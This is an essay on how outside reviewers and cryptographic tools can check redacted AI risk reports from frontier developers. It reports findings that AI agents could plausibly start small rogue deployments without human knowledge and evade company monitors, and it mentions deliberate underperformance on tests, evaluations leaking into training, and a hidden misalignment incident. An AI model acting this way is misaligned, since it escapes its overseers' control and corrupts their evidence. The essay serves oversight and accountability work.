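The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for a highly capable model involves doubling the rate of progress. An acceleration slightly above 2 would not have met the threshold by itself, since the policy also requires signs that progress will keep accelerating. Still, a reader who saw only the public sentence would probably have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November, agreed that the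 models covered by the report posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Commercial secrecy is a weak reason for leaving out the uncertainty. If a rival learned that the true figure was about 2, and possibly higher, it would learn almost nothing that the public sentence hadn't already revealed. The measurements behind the estimate may be valuable secrets, but Anthropic could have admitted the uncertainty without publishing them.

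A mark might not have helped, because the public sentence seems complete by itself. The policy's questions about redactions also do not clearly cover a public statement that is more confident than the private text. A reviewer could check for this by comparing the two versions of each of the report's main conclusions and noting where the public one sounds more certain.

METR was able to publish this discrepancy, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its separate assessment of the company's research speed.

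### Two hundred employees

Employees know things about the company that outside reviewers wouldn't think to ask about. An engineer who maintains a safeguard may notice at once that the report overstates how well the safeguard works. For the pilot report, Anthropic showed the redacted text to its technical employees and asked its internal Stress-Testing Team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The team also reviewed the report's argument, and METR received full and redacted versions of that review.

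Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the unredacted report. The policy now guarantees them only a version with minimal redactions, because Anthropic wanted to restrict some highly sensitive information that is material to its risk assessment. This is a sensible precaution against leaks in a growing company, but it means fewer employees can check the redactions that matter most. The policy also does not specify how Anthropic chooses the 200.

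Employees of the same company do not act independently, which makes it less likely that at least one of the 200 readers would report a bad redaction. They may all fear the same consequences or assume that a colleague has already complained, and many own shares whose value could fall if the company published something alarming. If each reader independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a bad redaction, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. In the extreme case where they all react in the same way, the chance would be 1 percent, the same as with a single reader.

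Staff who use the policy's reporting channel can choose between at least two recipients. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. This matters because the officer approves the report and can decide whether it is significantly redacted. Anthropic promises to investigate every complaint, protect the person who made it from retaliation, and update the board each quarter. It must promptly notify the board of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it says only that it "may" notify the public.

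The channel is better suited to reporting omissions than excessive redactions. Anthropic has promised only to "aim to minimize redactions", so an employee would find it hard to show that an unnecessary one broke the policy. But the policy requires a report to include any considerations "material to our risk analysis". An employee who knew about a serious fault that appeared in neither the redacted nor the unredacted version could point to a specific breach. They could also report an unmarked deletion, because Anthropic must disclose the existence of every redaction.

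An outside reviewer can help by asking what employees have said. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether there had been any whistleblowing about the risk report or the documents it relied on. The company could still give an incomplete answer, and it might not know about a complaint that an employee had taken elsewhere. Anthropic also plans to commission an outside check of its compliance with the policy about once a year. This check covers only procedure, so it might establish that Anthropic investigated a complaint about a redaction, but not whether the complaint was right.

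### The model's review and the missing incident

The Claude model that reviewed the August report could search more widely than a typical employee, so it could compare the draft section on misalignment with what staff had written to each other. It found the section candid and largely faithful to the record but made three criticisms, including its objection to the fully redacted incident.

The other two criticisms were about what the draft left out or played down. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It added that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. This weakens the evidence from those evaluations, since a model that has seen a test may have learned to pass it. The model also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about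 whether to raise the misalignment rating. An outside reader might not have learned any of this by comparing the public and private reports.

The redacted incident probably bears directly on Anthropic's argument. A main claim of the August report is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. To assess that claim, readers need to know what misbehaviour Anthropic has seen and how bad it was. If the company hid one of its most informative examples, the published ones may give a misleading picture.

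Anthropic may have had a good reason for the redaction. A full account might have identified a customer, exposed a weakness that staff had not yet repaired, or taught future models how to misbehave. None of these risks would normally require removing everything. The company could have described the kind of misbehaviour, how much harm it did or could have done, whether it happened more than once, and whether staff discovered it through routine checks or by chance. Readers would still have had to rely on Anthropic's interpretation of events, so an outside reviewer should compare such a summary with the original.

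Anthropic's rules would not require a review of this section of the report, because the company had not concluded that its models were highly capable. The Trust could still request one. Even a short statement that the redaction was reasonable, or that Anthropic could have published a summary, would help settle the matter.

An AI reviewer has weaknesses besides its conflict of interest. Anthropic decided what the model could read and what to ask it, and published a single review. Another run with a slightly different prompt might have produced other criticisms. A less honest company could run the review ten times and publish the mildest result. The process would be safer if an outsider wrote the prompt in advance and the company published every result, with secrets removed. Anthropic could also reduce the conflict of interest by running another developer's downloadable model on its own computers,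 which would avoid sending confidential records to a rival.

### What each reader can find

The problems a reviewer is likely to catch depend mostly on what they can compare the report with. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could see what the company had removed from the public version, but they had no independent access to its records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

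| Reader | Compares the public report with | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR in October 2026 | The internal report | Excessive redactions, wrong labels, overconfident wording | Facts missing from both versions |
| METR in March 2026 | The full report and answers to its questions | The same faults, plus weak evidence and some omissions | Subjects it did not ask about |
| Employees | The full report and their own experience | Omissions about systems they work on | Faults in other teams' work |
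| The Claude model in August 2026 | Internal messages, documents and code | Conflicts between the draft and the company's records | Events that nobody recorded, and faults it shares with the models under review |

These readers were unlikely to find the fault in the biological weapons filters by reading the February report, because Anthropic did not know about it. An employee on the right team or a reviewer who asked for proof that the filters were working could have found it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the August report had moderately improved their opinion overall, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An outside reviewer can give readers more reason to presume this but cannot prove it.

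METR has also reviewed only parts of the two most recent full reports. In the February report, it reviewed the section on automated research, so it has published no opinion on the redacted appendix 7.7. In the August report, it reviewed misalignment and automated research but not chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had to correct its earlier rating. If the August report had required a full review, Anthropic would have had to show every section to at least one outside reviewer.

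A reviewer can achieve more by seeing a report before it is published. METR saw the 2025 pilot report before publication, and its draft review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After both sides made revisions, the published review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. METR's two reviews of the August 2026 report appeared 67 and 83 days after the report. Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months, so the August report had been current for much of that time before readers could learn that a central estimate was less certain than it looked.

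## Who controls what a reviewer may publish

An outside reviewer may read everything a developer has hidden and still be unable to publish what matters most. This happened with METR's 5 November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR unprecedented access to data about its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

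### The November assessment

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on training, computing power and staffing, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell model use, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

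METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

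Outsiders can dispute the estimate of 2, for example by arguing that 1.4 is fairer, because METR published the range and the alternatives. The finding about bottlenecks is much harder to dispute because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, according to the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Bottlenecks determine whether research keeps getting faster, so they may matter more than the current speed to anyone worried about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems.

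Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and state whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted text. These two rights follow the approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October. METR was also free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Without the right to disclose redactions, METR would have had to publish a text that looked complete despite Anthropic's deletions. The right to state what a finding depends on is just as useful, because a reader who knows only that Anthropic removed something cannot tell whether it was a minor example or METR's main evidence.

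Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. The redacted evidence could be the most informative available and still leave experts divided. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff on the project endorsed the headline estimate, which implies that some did not.

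### An index written by the reader

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table and descriptions elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions. The table resembles a Vaughn index, in which an agency explains its own deletions under FOIA, except that here METR, which wanted to publish the evidence, describes what is missing.

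METR is better placed than Anthropic to judge whether a deletion is material, because only METR knows which evidence changed its mind. A developer would have to guess, and it has a motive to say that a deletion hardly matters. METR may have a slight motive to exaggerate, since knowing important secrets makes a reviewer seem more important, but a false claim would be risky because Anthropic's staff have read the same material.

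However, METR cannot give the reason for a deletion. It can report that a forecast is missing, but only Anthropic can explain what a rival would do with it. Anthropic's only explanation was that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That explanation would cover both a figure for computing power and an engineer's opinion about bottlenecks, though these would help a rival to very different degrees. The D.C. Circuit rejected the FBI's coded index in the King case because it was similarly general.

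Anthropic also had some control over the table itself. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. A FOIA judge can decide whether a description is as full as it can safely be, but nobody had that role here.

A better index would have two authors. The reviewer would describe the missing evidence and what it supports, the developer would explain the harm, and the reviewer would respond. An entry might look like this invented one:

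| Field | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Reviewer | Staff estimates of how long experiments wait for computing power |
| What it supports | Reviewer | Our finding that waiting times will not stop the acceleration within a year |
| Would the finding survive without it? | Reviewer | Yes, but we would be much less confident |
| Harm from disclosure | Developer | A rival could work out how we divide computing power between training and experiments |
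| Response | Reviewer | We agree about the exact figures, but a range would be safe to publish |

The last row would give critics something more specific to press the developer about than anything in METR's March review of an Anthropic report.

The same redaction rights applied to METR's companion review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, with a much less troubling result. METR described every important redaction in the text and did not complain that it had lost most of its best evidence. Readers therefore need a new statement about redactions with each publication, even when the contract is the same.

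### One sentence for four companies

In May 2026 METR had used a much shorter statement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, with access to the reasoning the models write before they answer, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures.

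In a one-sentence redaction statement, METR declared that companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. This assurance is more credible than the same one from a company, because METR had seen the missing information and had less reason to hide it. But METR admitted that its judgement of importance was subjective. Companies had removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, and METR had not marked those deletions.

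Such details can matter to someone who disagrees with the reviewer. Suppose METR had already concluded from several tests that agents could evade a company's monitors, and the company removed an account of one agent doing so. The removal would not change METR's conclusion, so the sentence would still be accurate. But the account might have persuaded a sceptic who thought the tests were unrealistic.

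Companies could also ask METR to anonymize information about them, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. This would have made it hard for readers to tell which of the four was most careless.

The pilot's most serious weakness was that a company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its private information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, METR would have published a report on the other four, and its sentence about redactions would still have been true. Nothing suggests that any company left, but the public would not have known if one had. METR could prevent this next time by naming the participants before it starts.

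The pilot improved on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. The four companies could not approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits in response. A company that can remove facts but not conclusions cannot force METR to publish a favourable verdict, but it can make an unfavourable one look poorly supported.

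### What the new contracts allow

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement with much deeper access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

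Anthropic described this power to redact as narrow. Three weeks later, METR published the assessment from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. METR had started that work in August, so it may have agreed to broader redaction rights before the October announcement. But the terms may also restrict the kind of information Anthropic can remove rather than the amount. Anthropic gave computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive subjects, and a study of research speed consists largely of information about them.

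Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. These limits could matter a great deal for the August report's section on the risk of biological weapons, which METR's reviews did not cover. If SecureBio reviewed that section under its weaker publication rights, readers would have less assurance about it.

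OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. In November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to study how models work inside. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

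A delay is sometimes clearly justified. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from another nonprofit found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to METR's summary. Publishing the details before OpenAI repaired the system would have helped anyone trying to evade it. Security researchers often give a company a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then publish regardless. A fixed period would suit AI assessments too, because a company that could keep asking for more time might delay a finding until it had replaced the model.

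The agreed scope may restrict a reviewer more than any redaction, and it leaves no mark in the text. If a developer confines a reviewer to one monitoring system, the reviewer cannot discover that another system has failed, and the developer has nothing to redact. Anthropic redacted heavily in November partly because it had shown METR so much. Ranking developers by the number of words they removed would therefore reward those that showed reviewers the least. Reviewers should publish their scope, along with any requests for access that the developer refused.

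The contracts should also let every assessor disclose that redactions occurred. METR's stated approach includes this right, so METR presumably wanted it from OpenAI too. A smaller organisation that needs the work may have less power to insist on it.

### The case against METR

The fewer facts a reviewer can publish, the more its independence matters, because readers have to rely on its judgement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no. The newsletter essay appeared in September, before Anthropic announced its terms.

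Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with similar ties would have to withdraw.

Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens that would be expensive to buy. Its funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but concedes there is no proof.

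METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also revoke any power METR has over it, so METR's staff know that the company could remove them if they became too troublesome.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic. In May METR (2026) faulted the evidence in an Anthropic risk report, and in November it disagreed with the company about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. A METR employee has also found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published these findings.

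But this evidence is about METR's conclusions, and the pressure may affect what it discloses more than what it concludes. A reviewer can be honest about the level of risk and still be too accommodating about what the public gets to read. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR admitted that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced its work. It had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for admitting the influence.

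The objection about money seems weaker. Companies normally pay the accounting firms that audit them, so METR's refusal of cash is stricter than ordinary auditing practice. The free tokens create some dependence, since METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. But METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to buy some of what it now receives free.

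The staffing objection depends on what people expect METR to do. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year of one person's work. That was enough to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but it would be far too little to supervise everything the company does. METR has said that it does not claim to have audited anyone, but there is a danger that other people will treat its reviews as audits.

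Anthropic can end the arrangement, and nobody has a good answer to that objection. Removing METR would embarrass Anthropic after its public promises, which gives METR some protection, but only if people find out. METR therefore needs a guaranteed right to announce that its access has ended and to publish the work it has finished. The pilot, by contrast, let companies leave silently.

Another way to check a reviewer is to look at its evidence. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, argued for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), about six weeks before the November assessment appeared. She wrote that outsiders should have to trust only that a reviewer is not lying, and should be able to judge for themselves whether it interpreted the evidence well. If reviewers explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which ones are competent,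 and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Cotra thought METR came fairly close to this standard when it investigated the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. The November assessment fell well short because readers could not see most of the evidence that had persuaded METR.

Even so, the published part was useful. Cotra had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted text. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she used the public version to argue that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Readers could compare the published figures with Anthropic's policy and decide who was right, without having to trust that friendships hadn't biased METR or Cotra.

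### Bank examiners

Anthropic has compared the METR team with resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside the largest banks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, cited banking as a precedent in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The comparison fits the team's daily work, because examiners also read internal records and question staff instead of relying on what a bank publishes, but it fits the team's powers much less well.

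| | Resident bank examiner | METR team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | A government agency | Anthropic |
| Can the company end the access? | No | Yes |
| Who pays? | The agency, often from fees charged to many banks | METR, which gets free tokens from Anthropic |
| Can the reviewer force a change? | The agency can order one and impose fines | No |
| Does the public see the findings? | Usually not | Yes, after redactions |

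Gyges calls the comparison a malicious lie intended to sabotage regulation. That accusation goes further than the evidence, because Amodei presented the arrangement as a voluntary step and wanted other companies to take it too. But Gyges is right that an examiner the bank could dismiss would be a very different kind of official.

METR does better than bank supervisors in the last row of the table. Bank examination reports are normally confidential, and one of FOIA's nine exemptions covers them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned that number from a Federal Reserve review published after the collapse. An AI regulator that copied bank supervision exactly would have more power than METR to make a company fix a problem, but it would tell the public less.

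Bank supervisors can also become too close to the companies they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned the finance professor David Beim to review its failures, and he found that supervisors had deferred too much to banks. Their legal authority and government salaries did not prevent this. A partial remedy is to rotate staff regularly so that nobody spends years among the same colleagues. American law also makes some senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. METR could adopt both rules without legislation.

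### Other ways to choose and pay reviewers

If a public body appointed the reviewer, a developer could no longer pick a friendly one or dismiss a critical one. The government could assign each risk report to one of several approved organisations, perhaps at random, so it would not need to employ the experts itself. The main difficulty is that officials may have their own reasons to favour or punish a company. A fixed term for the reviewer and a requirement to publish its findings would reduce this risk but not remove it.

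Licensing would set minimum standards for expertise, security and conflicts of interest. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would license private verification organisations, but the largest developers would still hire them. A licensed reviewer that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The credit-rating agencies had official recognition when they gave top ratings to mortgage bonds that failed in the financial crisis, but the banks that sold those bonds had chosen and paid the agencies.

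Setting the standards for a licence would also be difficult, because the field is small and a ban on close friendships with company employees might exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. A sensible rule might forbid reviewers from owning a developer's shares or assessing a former employer until some years after leaving, and require them to publish lesser ties. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that a reviewer's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second organisation with access to the same hidden data can repeat such tests to check whether the first was too lenient.

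Good experimental evidence supports combining independent assignment with pooled funding. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly selected some factories for a different system. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other people recheck some readings, and later paid the auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

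The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the central fund contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than an opinion about whether an AI model might sabotage its developer. But the auditors had faced the same temptation as an AI reviewer, because a factory could replace an auditor who reported too much.

A common fund would be cheap for frontier developers. METR recently raised $71 million. Even if it spent all of that in a year, five developers splitting the bill would pay $14.2 million each, and Gyges describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar business. The fund could also buy tokens at normal prices, so reviewers would no longer need them as gifts. But a company could still refuse access to its internal records, so pooled funding would work properly only with a legal duty to admit the reviewer.

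### Someone to settle disputed redactions

A reviewer with secure access and funding would still need a way to contest a redaction. At present METR can object but cannot overrule the company. A neutral arbiter, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could settle the few redactions the two sides disagree on.

The arbiter could borrow a method from salary disputes in American baseball, where the player and the team each propose a figure and the arbitrators must choose one of the two. The reviewer and the developer would each propose wording for the disputed passage, and the arbiter would pick the more reasonable version. A developer that wanted to remove everything might lose to a reviewer that offered a harmless range, so each side would have a reason to be moderate. Under this method, Anthropic might have had to offer at least a summary of the bottleneck analysis in the November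 assessment. The arbiter would need to decide within a few weeks, and the reviewer could publish in the meantime and mark the passage as disputed.

The arbiter can correct an unjustified redaction later, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous method once other people have copied it. It would therefore make sense for the arbiter's rulings to be binding when a developer redacts commercial secrets, but only advisory when the redacted text could help someone cause serious harm. The developer might then relabel its commercial secrets as dangerous, so the arbiter would also need the power to decide which label was correct.

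Every additional reader also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a digital key and used up credits for public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An arbiter could avoid much of this risk by reading the disputed passages on the developer's premises and keeping no copy.

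## Proving later that a redacted text was not changed

METR's approval of a redaction applies only to the text it read, and developers revise their reports. In 2026 METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and promised an update if later changes to the public text affected its opinions. If Anthropic released the redacted passages in 2028, readers could not tell whether they were the ones METR had approved. California requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, but nobody else has to keep a copy. A company that had an accident in the meantime might be tempted to replace a redacted reassurance with a warning. It could avoid suspicion of this by publishing a short code, computed from the unredacted text, with the original report.

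### Hashes and commitments

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who runs SHA-256 on the same text gets the same code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code, or to recover an unknown text from its code except by guessing.

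A developer could publish H(*m*), the hash of a hidden passage *m*, and reveal *m* later. Readers would hash the revealed passage and compare the result with H(*m*). The two would differ if the developer had changed even a comma.

A hash does not hide a passage that is easy to guess. A percentage with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, from 0.0 to 100.0, and a laptop can hash them all and find the match in well under a second. The virology test score in the invented risk report is even easier to guess, because a test with 200 questions has only 201 possible scores. A deliberately slow hash function would not help much, because even at one second per guess, trying all 1,001 values takes only 17 minutes.

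The solution is to hash the passage together with a long random number *r*, and publish

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

A 256-bit *r* has about 10^77 possible values, and anyone testing a guess at the percentage would have to guess *r* as well. Cryptographers call *c* a commitment. It hides *m* until the developer publishes *r* and *m*, and it prevents the developer from substituting a different passage.

The length of *r* has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could choose an *r* that ends in the word "not" and open the same commitment either as "reliable" or, by moving "not" from *r* to the passage, as "not reliable". Each passage also needs its own random number, since opening one commitment would otherwise help people guess the others. The developer must not lose *r*, because without it nobody can check the passage. An outside reviewer should also keep a copy, since a company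 that regretted a passage might discard the number deliberately.

The reviewer should also calculate the code from the text it read and print that code in its review. Otherwise a developer could show the reviewer one passage and publish a code calculated from another. For a report with five redactions, this would add five lines to the review.

Opening a commitment proves that the developer had the exact passage now revealed when it published the code. The passage may still be false, omit something important or have been redacted without good reason. The code also doesn't show how long the hidden text is, because it has 64 characters whether the text is one word or twenty pages. If Anthropic had published a commitment for appendix 7.7, readers still would not have known how much was missing.

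### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

No frontier developer appears to publish cryptographic commitments for the redactions in its risk reports. The closest precedent is Anthropic's handling of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic published hashes of the details of many unrepaired flaws and promised to reveal the details after the flaws were fixed. It now keeps a public ledger in which each entry contains a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding. Until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, the entry shows only the hash and a date.

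The date listed with a hash is weaker evidence than the hash itself. Anthropic takes the date from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day the company calculated the hash or first listed it. If an entry was dated January but first listed in March, outsiders could be sure only that Anthropic had the text by March. A risk report avoids most of this problem because many people download it on the day it comes out, and their copies would include the hashes.

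Anthropic therefore already has the tools and could use them on five redactions in minutes. Its lawyers might be reluctant, because publishing a commitment would make it more noticeable if the company later refused to open it.

### A hash tree

A developer can commit to many passages with a single code by arranging their hashes in a tree. For eight passages it works like this:

1. Hash each passage with its own random number, which gives h₁ = H(r₁, m₁) and so on up to h₈.
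2. Hash the results in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
3. Hash those in pairs: h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈).
4. Hash the last pair to get the root, H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈), and publish it.

To open passage 3 while keeping the other seven hidden, the developer reveals m₃, r₃ and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. A reader calculates h₃ from m₃ and r₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈. If the result matches the published root, this passage was third in the original.

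For eight passages, a plain list of eight hashes would work almost as well. The tree is more useful for the records behind a report, because doubling the number of records adds only one hash to each opening. Opening one transcript in a tree of the roughly 141,000 test transcripts that Anthropic searched in July 2026 would take 18 hashes, or 576 bytes with SHA-256. If an inspector waited for the root before picking a random sample, the developer could not then swap a damaging transcript for a harmless one.

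The developer could still leave the damaging transcript out of the tree. This can also happen by accident, since a tree built from the transcripts that Anthropic's search found would have lacked the ones it missed. It would be safer if the testing software added each transcript automatically as soon as the test ended.

### Signatures that survive redaction

A digital signature shows who approved a text. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An ordinary signature becomes invalid if someone changes or deletes even one word, so it can't verify a document that another party has redacted.

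A redactable signature remains valid after deletions but not after other changes. It would suit the July version of the FRONTIER Act, under which an outside organisation would write assessments and the developer would redact them. In a simple version, the organisation pairs each passage of the assessment with a random number, builds a hash tree from the pairs and signs the root. To remove a passage, the developer replaces it and its random number with their hash. Readers can rebuild the root from the visible passages, their random numbers and the substituted hashes, and then check the signature.

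Readers would know that every visible passage came from the signed original, in the same order, and where the developer had removed something. The developer could not have reworded a sentence or deleted text without marking the deletion. Some signature schemes also let the signer protect certain passages from deletion, and an auditor could protect its conclusion and its statement about redactions this way.

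With this method, a developer cannot replace an exact score with a range, because the range was not in the signed text. The auditor would have to include the score and the range as separate passages and let the developer delete the score. If the developer signs its own report, the signature adds little, since the developer can rewrite a passage before signing it.

### Audits inside protected hardware

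A redacted test score may match the developer's original report and still be wrong, perhaps because staff tested a different model. To rule that out, readers need evidence about the test itself.

Some computer chips can provide a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's operator should be unable to read it or interfere. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test AI models there:

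1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The sealed area starts up from publicly known software, and the chip signs a hash of that software so that both sides can check it.
3. The developer sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted.
4. The program runs the test and outputs one overall result.
5. The chip signs a record that links the result to hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and the record goes into a public log.

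Users can later get a signed record with each reply, showing that it came from the model that took the test.

For the invented virology test, the program could output just the range "between 55 and 60 percent", and nobody would need to see the exact score. The developer would not see the questions either, so it could not train the model on them. But the record would not show whether the questions were hard enough or whether the model had deliberately done badly.

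The prototype ran a compressed version of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an unprotected ordinary processor. The protected system was also about 110 times slower. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 58.9 to 51.4 percent, and compression probably explains much of the drop. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times. But they noted that this protection did not yet extend across several GPUs, which a frontier model would need.

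Readers must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what its H100 chip protects against, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. This is a serious gap if the developer owns the computer, because its engineers could take the machine apart. Running the audit in somebody else's data centre would reduce that risk. The auditor could also repeat the audit on chips from several manufacturers. Anyone faking the result would then have to compromise all the chips, but a single compromised chip could leak the model.

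### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it does not depend on a chip manufacturer. If the developer has committed to its exact virology score, it can prove that the committed number lies between 55 and 60 without opening the commitment. Such range proofs take little computation, and they would let readers check that a published range contains the hidden figure, though not that the figure is correct.

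Proving that a result came from a particular model takes far more work, because each token of a reply requires billions of multiplications. In simplified form, the prover commits to the model's weights and the intermediate results, then expresses the rules of the calculation as equations between polynomials. A mistake anywhere makes the two sides of some equation different. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less can agree at no more than *d* points, so a check at one point chosen at random from *p* possibilities misses the mistake with probability at most *d*/*p*. If *d* is a million and *p* is 2^64, that is at most about 1 in 18 trillion. The prover gets the random points by hashing its commitments, so it must commit before it learns the points and cannot arrange its mistakes to avoid them.

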